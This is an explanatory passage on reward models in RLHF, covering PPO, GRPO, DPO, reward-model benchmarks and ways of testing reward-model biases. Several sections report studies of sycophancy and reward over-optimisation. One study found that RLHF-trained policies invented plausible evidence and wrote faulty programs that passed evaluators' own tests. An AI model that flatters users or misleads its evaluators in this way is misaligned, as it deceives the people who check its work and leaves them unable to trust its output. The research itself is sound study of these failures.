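Developers can't compute the optimum directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible answer. Their algorithms work towards it by trial and error, raising the probability of tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowering it for tokens in answers that scored worse.

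Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses another network, called the value model, to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished answer. The value model is often about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train because the reward model usually gives its score only at the last token. PPO also limits the gain from changing a token's probability in a single update, which keeps the policy from changing too much after a few answers that scored well by chance. In RLHF, developers usually build the KL penalty into the reward by subtracting, at each token, β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for that token and the reference policy's.

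*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The resulting number is the training signal for every token in that answer. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The paper used GRPO to train a model on mathematics, but the algorithm also works with preference reward models. Lamparth and colleagues used it with one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

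Dividing by the standard deviation changes the earlier point about scale, because doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the training signal the same. The signal depends instead on how large a feature's bonus is compared with the other score differences in the group. Suppose 64 answers about the basil are equally good and only one ends with "You've got this!". That answer gets a signal of nearly 8, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05. Real groups vary in other ways, which dilutes the effect, but on prompts where the answers hardly differ in quality, GRPO can magnify a trivial preference.

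Real training runs also depart from the formula because they usually stop well before the optimum and can reinforce only what the policy actually writes. A feature found in 1% of answers appears in just under half of all groups of 64 answers, so GRPO has many chances to reward it. A feature found in one answer in a million would hardly ever appear, even though the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of both features by the same factor.

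The network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, which would keep all the valid answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, and predicts that, with a small β, such a network will drift towards repeating a few valid answers. The prediction is qualitative, but it implies that training can destroy variety even when all valid answers score the same.

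The KL penalty may do less than one would expect from the objective. In PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the quality a policy reached at a given divergence, though they warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

### Implicit reward and direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum can also run backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

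r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that have become more likely than under the reference policy and negative for answers that have become less likely. The second term depends only on the prompt. In the basil example with β = 0.5, the confident answer's probability rose from 50% to 83%, which gives an implicit reward of 0.25, and the careful answer's fell from 50% to 17%, which gives −0.55. Adding the second term, 1.15, to each recovers the original scores of 1.4 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.8 in both cases (the figures are rounded).

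Any policy, even one that nobody trained on scores, has an implicit reward relative to a reference policy, which is the reward that would make that policy optimal. It matches the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum and the calculation uses the same β as training. Researchers also use it to look for what training favoured.

Rafailov and colleagues used the implicit reward to train policies without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x), which nobody can easily compute, cancels out. Putting implicit rewards in place of the scores gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

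loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

Each training step takes a pair of answers that labellers have judged. The policy and the reference policy each assign a probability to both answers, and these four probabilities determine the loss. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so both implicit rewards start at zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. The researchers found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

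DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate answers for another network to score during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single messages. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, both methods lead to the same optimum.

In practice, PPO and DPO learn from different answers. PPO gets a score for whatever the policy writes during training, including kinds of answer that no labeller saw. DPO learns only from the recorded pairs, and its loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers them to 0.8% and 0.2%. The loss falls, as intended, but the policy now gives the chosen answer less often, and the lost percentage point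 has moved to other answers, which may be better or worse than either.

In DPO, the probabilities of chosen answers often fall during training, which is not always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, explain that developers often first train the reference policy to imitate the chosen answers. Those answers are then typical of the reference policy, so their average probability tends to fall as the trained policy moves away from it in any direction. In their experiments, answer quality first rose as this happened and then fell, which showed that over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model.

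### Reading a reward curve

During reinforcement learning, developers plot the average score of the policy's answers against the number of training steps. A rising curve shows that the algorithm is working, in that the policy now writes answers the reward model scores more highly. A curve that stays flat from the start usually means there is a fault or β is too large.

Readers need to know how the curve was calculated to interpret it. Some plots show the raw score and others subtract the KL penalty. With GRPO, developers have to plot the scores from before the group average is subtracted, because afterwards the average is always zero. The curve can also rise without any change in the policy if one batch contains more prompts whose answers all tend to score highly. Developers can avoid this by using the same prompts at every check or by subtracting the reference policy's average score on each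 prompt.

Even a clean curve of average scores doesn't show how the answers have changed. If the line "You've got this!" spreads from 1% of answers to 60% and adds 0.5 to the score each time, the average rises by about 0.3, even if the advice is only as good as before. Better houseplant diagnoses could produce the same rise. To tell which happened, someone has to read answers from different points in the run or measure how often particular features appear.

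The curve also can't show whether people would agree that the answers have improved, because the same reward model is used to train the policy and to score it. If the reward model overrates confident advice, the plot will show progress as the policy grows more confident. As with the Pong agents, the scores become less trustworthy once the policy produces answers unlike those labellers compared. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward could keep rising after the gold reward had begun to fall. Developers therefore need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as new human comparisons between answers from several points in the run.

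A policy can keep changing after its average score has levelled off. It can drift between answers that score equally well, which raises the KL divergence but leaves the average score unchanged. This drift could still matter to users if it affects something the reward model doesn't measure.

DPO does not score new answers during training, so developers often track the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. This accuracy is a poor guide to quality. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to those in the dataset, and found no discernible relationship among models of the same size.

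## Agreement with human labels and its limits

Developers usually test a reward model on human comparisons that they kept out of its training. The model scores both answers in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the labeller's choice gets the higher score. Random scores would give an accuracy of 50%.

Even an excellent reward model will agree with human labels well under 100% of the time, because people disagree with each other. If 69% of labellers choose the confident basil answer, a model that scores it higher will match a randomly picked labeller 69% of the time, the highest rate any scores could achieve on that pair. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared reward models with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The most accurate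 reward model agreed with the voters 66.6% of the time. A combination of several LLM judges (language models prompted to compare answers) agreed with them 68.6% of the time.

Each developer holds out different pairs, so accuracies from two developers aren't comparable. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a shared test with a public leaderboard, using prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Some of its labels follow from how its makers built the pairs, for example by pairing working code with buggy code. Accuracy on such pairs measures how well a reward model detects errors, not how closely its scores match people's tastes. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes two later benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether reward models' scores respond to subtle changes in content but not to differences in style, and RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios.

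### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. In five of the six task types, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the right answer highest, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The last column of the table gives the results of the model with the highest average in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

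| Task type | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors, according to two language models | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as the request warrants | 96.7 |
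| Focus | 495 | It stays on the user's topic | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally correct answers | 81.2 |

The Ties prompts are scored differently. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them all about equally. One part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The other depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. A model that gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.9 and "brown" 0.5 passes both parts. A model that gives them 3.0, 0.6 and 0.5 passes only the first. Although "red" and "green" are equally good answers, the best policy under those scores, with β at 0.5, would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by about 120.

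The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores on the six task types. The Skywork model scored 84.1, ahead of an LLM judge with 72 billion parameters (82.1) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5), although Gemini did much better on mathematics, at 89.8. Leading models on the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested LLM judges on RewardBench 2 but left out the Ties prompts, since the judges had to name a single best answer.

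### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers care about accuracy mainly because they hope a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. Checking this is expensive because it requires training a policy with each reward model and then having people judge the results. Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models while building the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark.

The benchmark has two parts. The first uses the Chatbot Arena votes, which the researchers divided into seven overlapping domains, such as mathematics and hard prompts. Its seven metrics include accuracy on single pairs and comparisons of whole chatbots, such as whether the reward model ranks the 20 chatbots in the data in the same order as the voters did. The second part uses 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following, with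 32 answers to each prompt and a program to check them. Its five metrics include accuracy and the quality of the answer that best-of-N would select.

The researchers then used DPO to train nine policies, one per reward model, from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the chosen one in each training pair, and the rejected one came from a rank drawn at random. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine policies and three Llama models that had not had this training.

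The best policy got an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best would be expected to win about 56% of votes against the worst. The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models, all of them strong performers on RewardBench, produced policies that users liked no better than the original model.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these results. Metrics based on ranking whole chatbots barely predicted them, probably because errors on individual pairs can cancel out when averaged over a chatbot's answers. Accuracy on the checkable prompts also predicted them, especially in mathematics, but less well than accuracy on the votes. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest domains predicted its policy's score better than its average accuracy did, which makes sense if training exploits whatever weaknesses the reward model has. Scores on the first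 RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the policies' results. That figure is very uncertain because there were only nine policies (a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95), and the researchers had compared many combinations of metric and domain. The best predictor and the outcome also both came from Chatbot Arena voters. When the researchers adjusted the outcome for style, the metrics based on votes predicted it slightly less well, while those based on correctness predicted it as well as before. The negative correlation with RewardBench is weak evidence about whether that benchmark distinguishes good reward models from bad ones, because the researchers had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores.

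Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models, though they judged the outcome with automatic benchmarks instead of human votes. With best-of-16, the RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. They also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

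Some high-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. This happened when the reward model and the policy had started from different versions of Llama, or when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a top-scoring reward model on their own starting model, instead of downloading the reward model.

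A more controlled experiment points the same way. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. The researchers trained a policy on each proxy and measured

(gain in gold reward from training on the proxy) / (gain from training on the gold reward itself).

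One measure of a proxy reward model is the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy, divided by the gain from training directly on the gold reward. If those gains were 1.5 and 2 points, the ratio would be 0.75. A proxy's accuracy correlated with this ratio at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but proxies of similar accuracy still differed considerably in how well their policies did and in how badly they over-optimised.

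Wen, Lou and colleagues also looked for test pairs that would make accuracy a better predictor of the outcome. Using answers from the policy itself did not consistently help. The quality of the two answers mattered more. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when each pair contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, which ran without a KL penalty and moved the policy further, it was most predictive when each pair contained a very good answer and a middling one. Scoring more answers per prompt also helped, even with the same labelling budget. However, the reward models in this experiment differed only in their random errors. Real reward models also make systematic errors, such as overrating long answers, which could further weaken the link between accuracy and the outcome.

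### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

Accuracy and best-of-N both depend only on the order of the reward model's scores, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results well. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy gives the confident basil answer with probability p and the careful one the rest of the time, and the reward model scores the careful one higher by a gap of Δ. When training starts, the push on the log-odds between the two answers is

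p × (1 − p) × Δ.

If the policy is equally likely to give either answer and the reward model scores them 0.8 apart, the push on the policy is 0.2. A second reward model that ranks the answers in the same order but scores them only 0.05 apart is just as accurate, yet its push is 16 times weaker. The policy can also learn slowly from the first reward model. If it already gives the confident answer 99% of the time, the push is about 25 times weaker than when both answers are equally likely, even though the scores are the same.

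In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. If the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers have low variance at the start, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly. In the example, this variance is p × (1 − p) × Δ². Accuracy doesn't determine the variance, so a less accurate reward model can train a better policy in the same time. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. No benchmark that tests reward models apart from the policy can detect this dependence, which may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from mismatched pairs of reward model and policy.

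GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so it doesn't learn more slowly when all the gaps between scores are small. Rescaling doesn't help when the answers hardly vary, because GRPO can't learn from a group that contains only the confident answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a reward model often doesn't need to be perfectly accurate to train a good policy. For example, a reward model might give very inaccurate scores to answers written in rhyme, but this would do no harm if the policy never wrote in rhyme.

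### When the labels are mistaken

A reward model can agree with its labellers because it has learned their mistakes. Testing it on held-out comparisons won't reveal this, because the same kind of people labelled them under the same conditions. For example, if labellers tend to choose confident plant-care advice that would kill the plant, a reward model that scores such advice highly will have high accuracy on these comparisons.

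The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train reward models for helpfulness. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then fitted a simple statistical model to predict the labellers' choices from these features. This model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

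Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer labellers preferred, though not always the strongest. They were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the labellers had at most a mild preference for agreement.

The researchers then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned to score helpfulness from human comparisons. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the sycophantic answer below a correction that also explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.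 Crowd-workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure may reflect the detail and polish of the sycophantic answers as much as their agreement with the user. For each misconception, the researchers sampled 4,096 sycophantic answers, kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest, and compared it with a correction that gave no details. The 45% figure is better evidence because both answers gave reasons, but the sycophantic answers were still far more persuasive than those a policy would normally write.

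Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made repeating the poem mistake less common. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues suggested that earlier training had contributed.

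Two later studies put less of the blame on human preferences. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) noted that agreeing with a user is often right, so they had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

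Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to who the labellers were and what the researchers asked them to do. This fits the contrast Sodhi and colleagues found between ordinary users and policy experts.

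Human preferences could still be a cause even when the margin is small, because training can amplify a weak preference, as with the line "You've got this!". Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. If the reward model learned that whole gap as a bonus for agreement, the best policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35. However, the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

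Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied policies instead of data, running three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate sample answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

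This is good evidence that sycophancy can appear without preference training. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the developers had used DPO or a related method for preference training. The models also had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one had scored 91.8% on one test before preference training, so its score had little room to rise. Preference training can also preserve a policy's existing habits. If developers draw the comparisons from the policy's own answers, the reward model can learn to favour the policy's quirks. In one such case, *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that the reward model scored the answer with the quirk higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs.

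Training can also make the labellers' mistakes more frequent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train policies of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained one policy on a reward model built from human judgements of such arguments, and another on one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, the policy wrote programs. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which was close to how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

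They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether answers were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Their approval rate rose after RLHF by 6.0 percentage points for the policy trained on judgements of arguments, 9.4 points for the one trained on Arena votes and 14.3 points for programs. The share of correct answers barely changed.

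Wrong answers became more convincing after RLHF. On questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' approval of its answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained policies gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but often failed the first one an evaluator tried. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set but all of the evaluators' tests.

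Reduced effort alone doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. But the reading task was very hard in the time allowed. Even before RLHF, the evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers, when guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. The programming result is therefore more informative, since their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People with more time might have been misled less often, and the researchers did not vary the evaluators' skill.

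As a check, Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

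## Testing whether a named feature raises the reward

A reward model can match its labellers' choices on most pairs and still give extra points for something nobody asked for. A researcher who suspects that a reward model overrates long answers might score many answers and compare the averages for long and short ones. The invented figures below cover 200 answers, scored by a reward model that gives every correct answer 2 points and every wrong one 0, whatever the length.

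| | Number of short answers | Their average score | Number of long answers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | 60 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.0 |
| All | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.6 |

Long answers score 0.8 points more on average, but only because more of them are correct. Long and short correct answers score the same, and so do long and short wrong ones. Length is therefore correlated with the reward but doesn't raise it. A policy would gain no reward by padding its answers, though it might still end up writing longer ones if working through problems in more detail helped it solve them.

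### Regressing scores on features

Regression extends this row-by-row comparison to many features at once. It gives each feature a weight, chosen so that the weights of an answer's features add up as closely as possible to its score. Each weight estimates how much its feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. In the invented data, a regression on length and correctness gives length a weight of 0 and correctness a weight of 2, but a regression on length alone gives length a weight of 0.8.

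Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied regression to a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark which of 19 features each text had. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, meaning the values that training was supposed to instil. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler" features, because a reward model might learn to score them by accident. Eloquence and a positive tone were among them. The regression was

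score = a + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error,

where each f is 1 if the text has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and a is a constant for the prompt. The constant absorbs whatever the two answers to a prompt have in common, so the weights depend only on how the answers differ. Revel and colleagues call each weight β the feature's imprint. When two features nearly always occur together, the data can't show which one deserves the credit, so the researchers dropped any feature if the others predicted more than 80% of its variation.

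They compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, an earlier one trained on three datasets and a later one trained on those three plus the Anthropic comparisons. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores cover similar ranges, so the figures are roughly comparable. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.81 means an eloquent answer would beat a plain but otherwise similar one 69% of the time. Training on the Anthropic data therefore moved the scores towards what the dataset's makers wanted but left a sizeable bonus for eloquence.

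The later model still disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had ordered correctly. Some of these labels were probably odd, since GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness matched the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right.

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has thought of and labelled accurately. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way of finding spoiler features, and that some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling. Labelling errors can also bias the weights on other features. Suppose that in the invented data the labeller misjudges the correctness of one answer in five, at random. A regression on length and the faulty labels gives length a weight of about 0.55, although length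 still has no effect. Long answers are more often correct, so the weight on length captures some of the effect of correctness that the labels miss.

The simple form of regression also assumes that a feature adds the same amount to every answer. If length added a point to correct answers and took a point off wrong ones, its single weight could come out near zero. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report something similar for the same Anthropic dataset, where individual features had weak effects but their interactions mattered.

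### Counterfactual pairs

The alternative to adjusting for other features is to change one feature and see what happens to the score. A researcher takes an answer, makes a second version that differs only in the feature of interest, and scores both. The effect of the feature is the average, over many prompts x, of

r(x, answer with the feature) − r(x, answer without it).

Statisticians call this the average treatment effect. The two basil answers from the start would make a poor counterfactual pair for confidence, because they also differ in length and advice. A better pair would be "You're overwatering it" and "You're probably overwatering it", each followed by the same instructions.

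For a feature like hedging, a fixed phrase is enough to make the pairs. For most others, researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answers. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change one attribute, such as sentiment, and leave everything else alone. It generally changed the sentiment, but it also nearly always corrected typos, whichever attribute it was asked to change.

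Such side effects bias the estimate. Suppose confidence adds 0.4 to the score and correct spelling adds 0.3. A careful answer with typos scores 0.6. When the language model makes it confident, it also fixes the typos, and the score rises to 1.3, so confidence appears to add 0.7. A confident answer with typos scores 1.0. When the model makes it careful and fixes the typos, the score falls to 0.9, so confidence appears to add only 0.1. The error changes sign because the version with corrected spelling is now the one without confidence.

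Researchers can detect unintended changes by having the language model change the feature back. If the first rewrite altered nothing else, the second should restore the original scores. Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of answers from the Anthropic dataset, changed it back, and scored the results with ArmoRM. The twice-rewritten answers had a visibly different score distribution from the originals, so the rewrites had changed more than sentiment.

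Their remedy is to leave the original out of the comparison. For an answer that starts without the feature, they use

r(rewrite that adds the feature) − r(second rewrite that removes it again).

In the example, the language model rewrites the careful answer with typos as a tidy confident answer, which scores 1.3, and then rewrites that as a tidy careful answer, which scores 0.9. The difference of 0.4 is the true effect of confidence. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two main assumptions. The side effects must not depend on whether the language model is adding or removing the feature, and they must change the score by the same amount either way.

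The assumption about direction can easily fail. Adding a hedge makes an answer longer and removing one makes it shorter, so part of any penalty for hedging might be a penalty for length, and rewriting twice would not remove the effect of length. Careful instructions can help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) turns vague answers back into concrete ones with a prompt that specifies roughly the same length and more depth on a single point. Researchers can also count words before and after, but they can't measure every property that a rewrite might change.

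Results also depend on which answers a researcher edits. Reber and colleagues report that adding a feature to answers that lack it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from answers that have it. If a policy rarely flatters its users, the effect of adding flattery is more useful for predicting whether training will teach it to flatter them.

### Five reward models and five suspected biases

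In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed set of these tests on recent reward models. They tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models (including the top scorer on RewardBench 2), an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words). They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer, which brought the average to 477 words. If length had no effect on the scores, the concise and verbose versions of the correct solution would score higher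 than the wrong one equally often.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model shows the traditional bias toward long answers. It could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when it was much longer. The four newer models penalised verbosity, and the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the traditional bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the curation. The verbose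 solutions had also been rewritten, while the wrong ones had not, so side effects of the rewriting could explain part of the fall. Rewriting the verbose solutions back to a concise form would show how much.

In the same four models, score and length had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 on RewardBench 2 (1 would mean that the longest answer always scored highest). The two results come from different prompts, so they don't contradict each other. But a researcher who had seen only the correlations would have concluded that these models overrate long answers, and correcting for that would have worsened the penalty on the maths problems.

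Pooling answers from different prompts can also inflate a correlation. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Across the five reward models, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value with all answers pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so 0.10 is the relevant figure for them.

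The hedging test used questions from four benchmarks on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". In their view, a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, the reward models' accuracy in scoring the correct answer higher fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and by between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. On the maths questions, the Skywork-Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong answer only 26.5% of the time. Nearly all the reward models also scored wrong answers lower when they were hedged, although the AllenAI model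 scored them higher on one benchmark.

These pairs need no rewriting by a language model, so they isolate the hedge much better than the verbose solutions isolate length. But the test covers only one blunt phrase before a short answer. In the careful basil answer, the doubt takes the form of advice on how to find out what is wrong, and a reward model might score that kind of hedge quite differently.

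To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a line to the prompt in which the user suggested an answer. They kept only the questions that the reward model had got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% (the larger Skywork-Qwen model) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. The AllenAI model favoured the user's answer 58% of the time when it was wrong and 99.6% of the time when it was right, so its scores largely followed the user in both cases. Using only questions the reward model had got right makes the result more convincing, because an inability to identify the right answer can't explain why the model favoured the user's wrong one.

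The position of an answer in a list of options also changed the scores. When the options appeared in a sentence, the Skywork-Llama model's accuracy on maths questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, there was no difference. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

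Fein and colleagues also examined whether reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers by 24 language models to real users' prompts. They calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under one model resembles that model's writing. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward.

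The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Shared lineage does not fully explain the correlations. The larger Skywork-Qwen model is built on Qwen3-8B, but its scores correlated more strongly with the style of a Llama model (0.17) than with that of Qwen3-8B (0.06).

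This is the weakest of the five results, because the researchers did not edit any text. Text that resembles Qwen2.5's might also be clearer or more accurate than the rest, just as the long answers in the invented table were more often correct. Testing the style itself would require comparing the same content written in two models' styles.

### Removing a direction from the network

Regression and counterfactual pairs use only a reward model's inputs and scores. Researchers who have the network itself can also intervene in how it computes them. The scalar head reads a list of numbers, h, at the last token. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

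r = w·h + b.

Here w is the list of weights, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. To find where h represents verbosity, Fein and colleagues took the average h for the verbose correct solutions and subtracted the average h for the concise ones:

p = (average h of verbose solutions − average h of concise solutions) / length of that difference.

Dividing by the length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) gives p a length of 1, so it represents only a direction. The product p·h measures how far an answer lies in the verbose direction. Researchers call p a linear probe and this way of building it the difference-of-means method.

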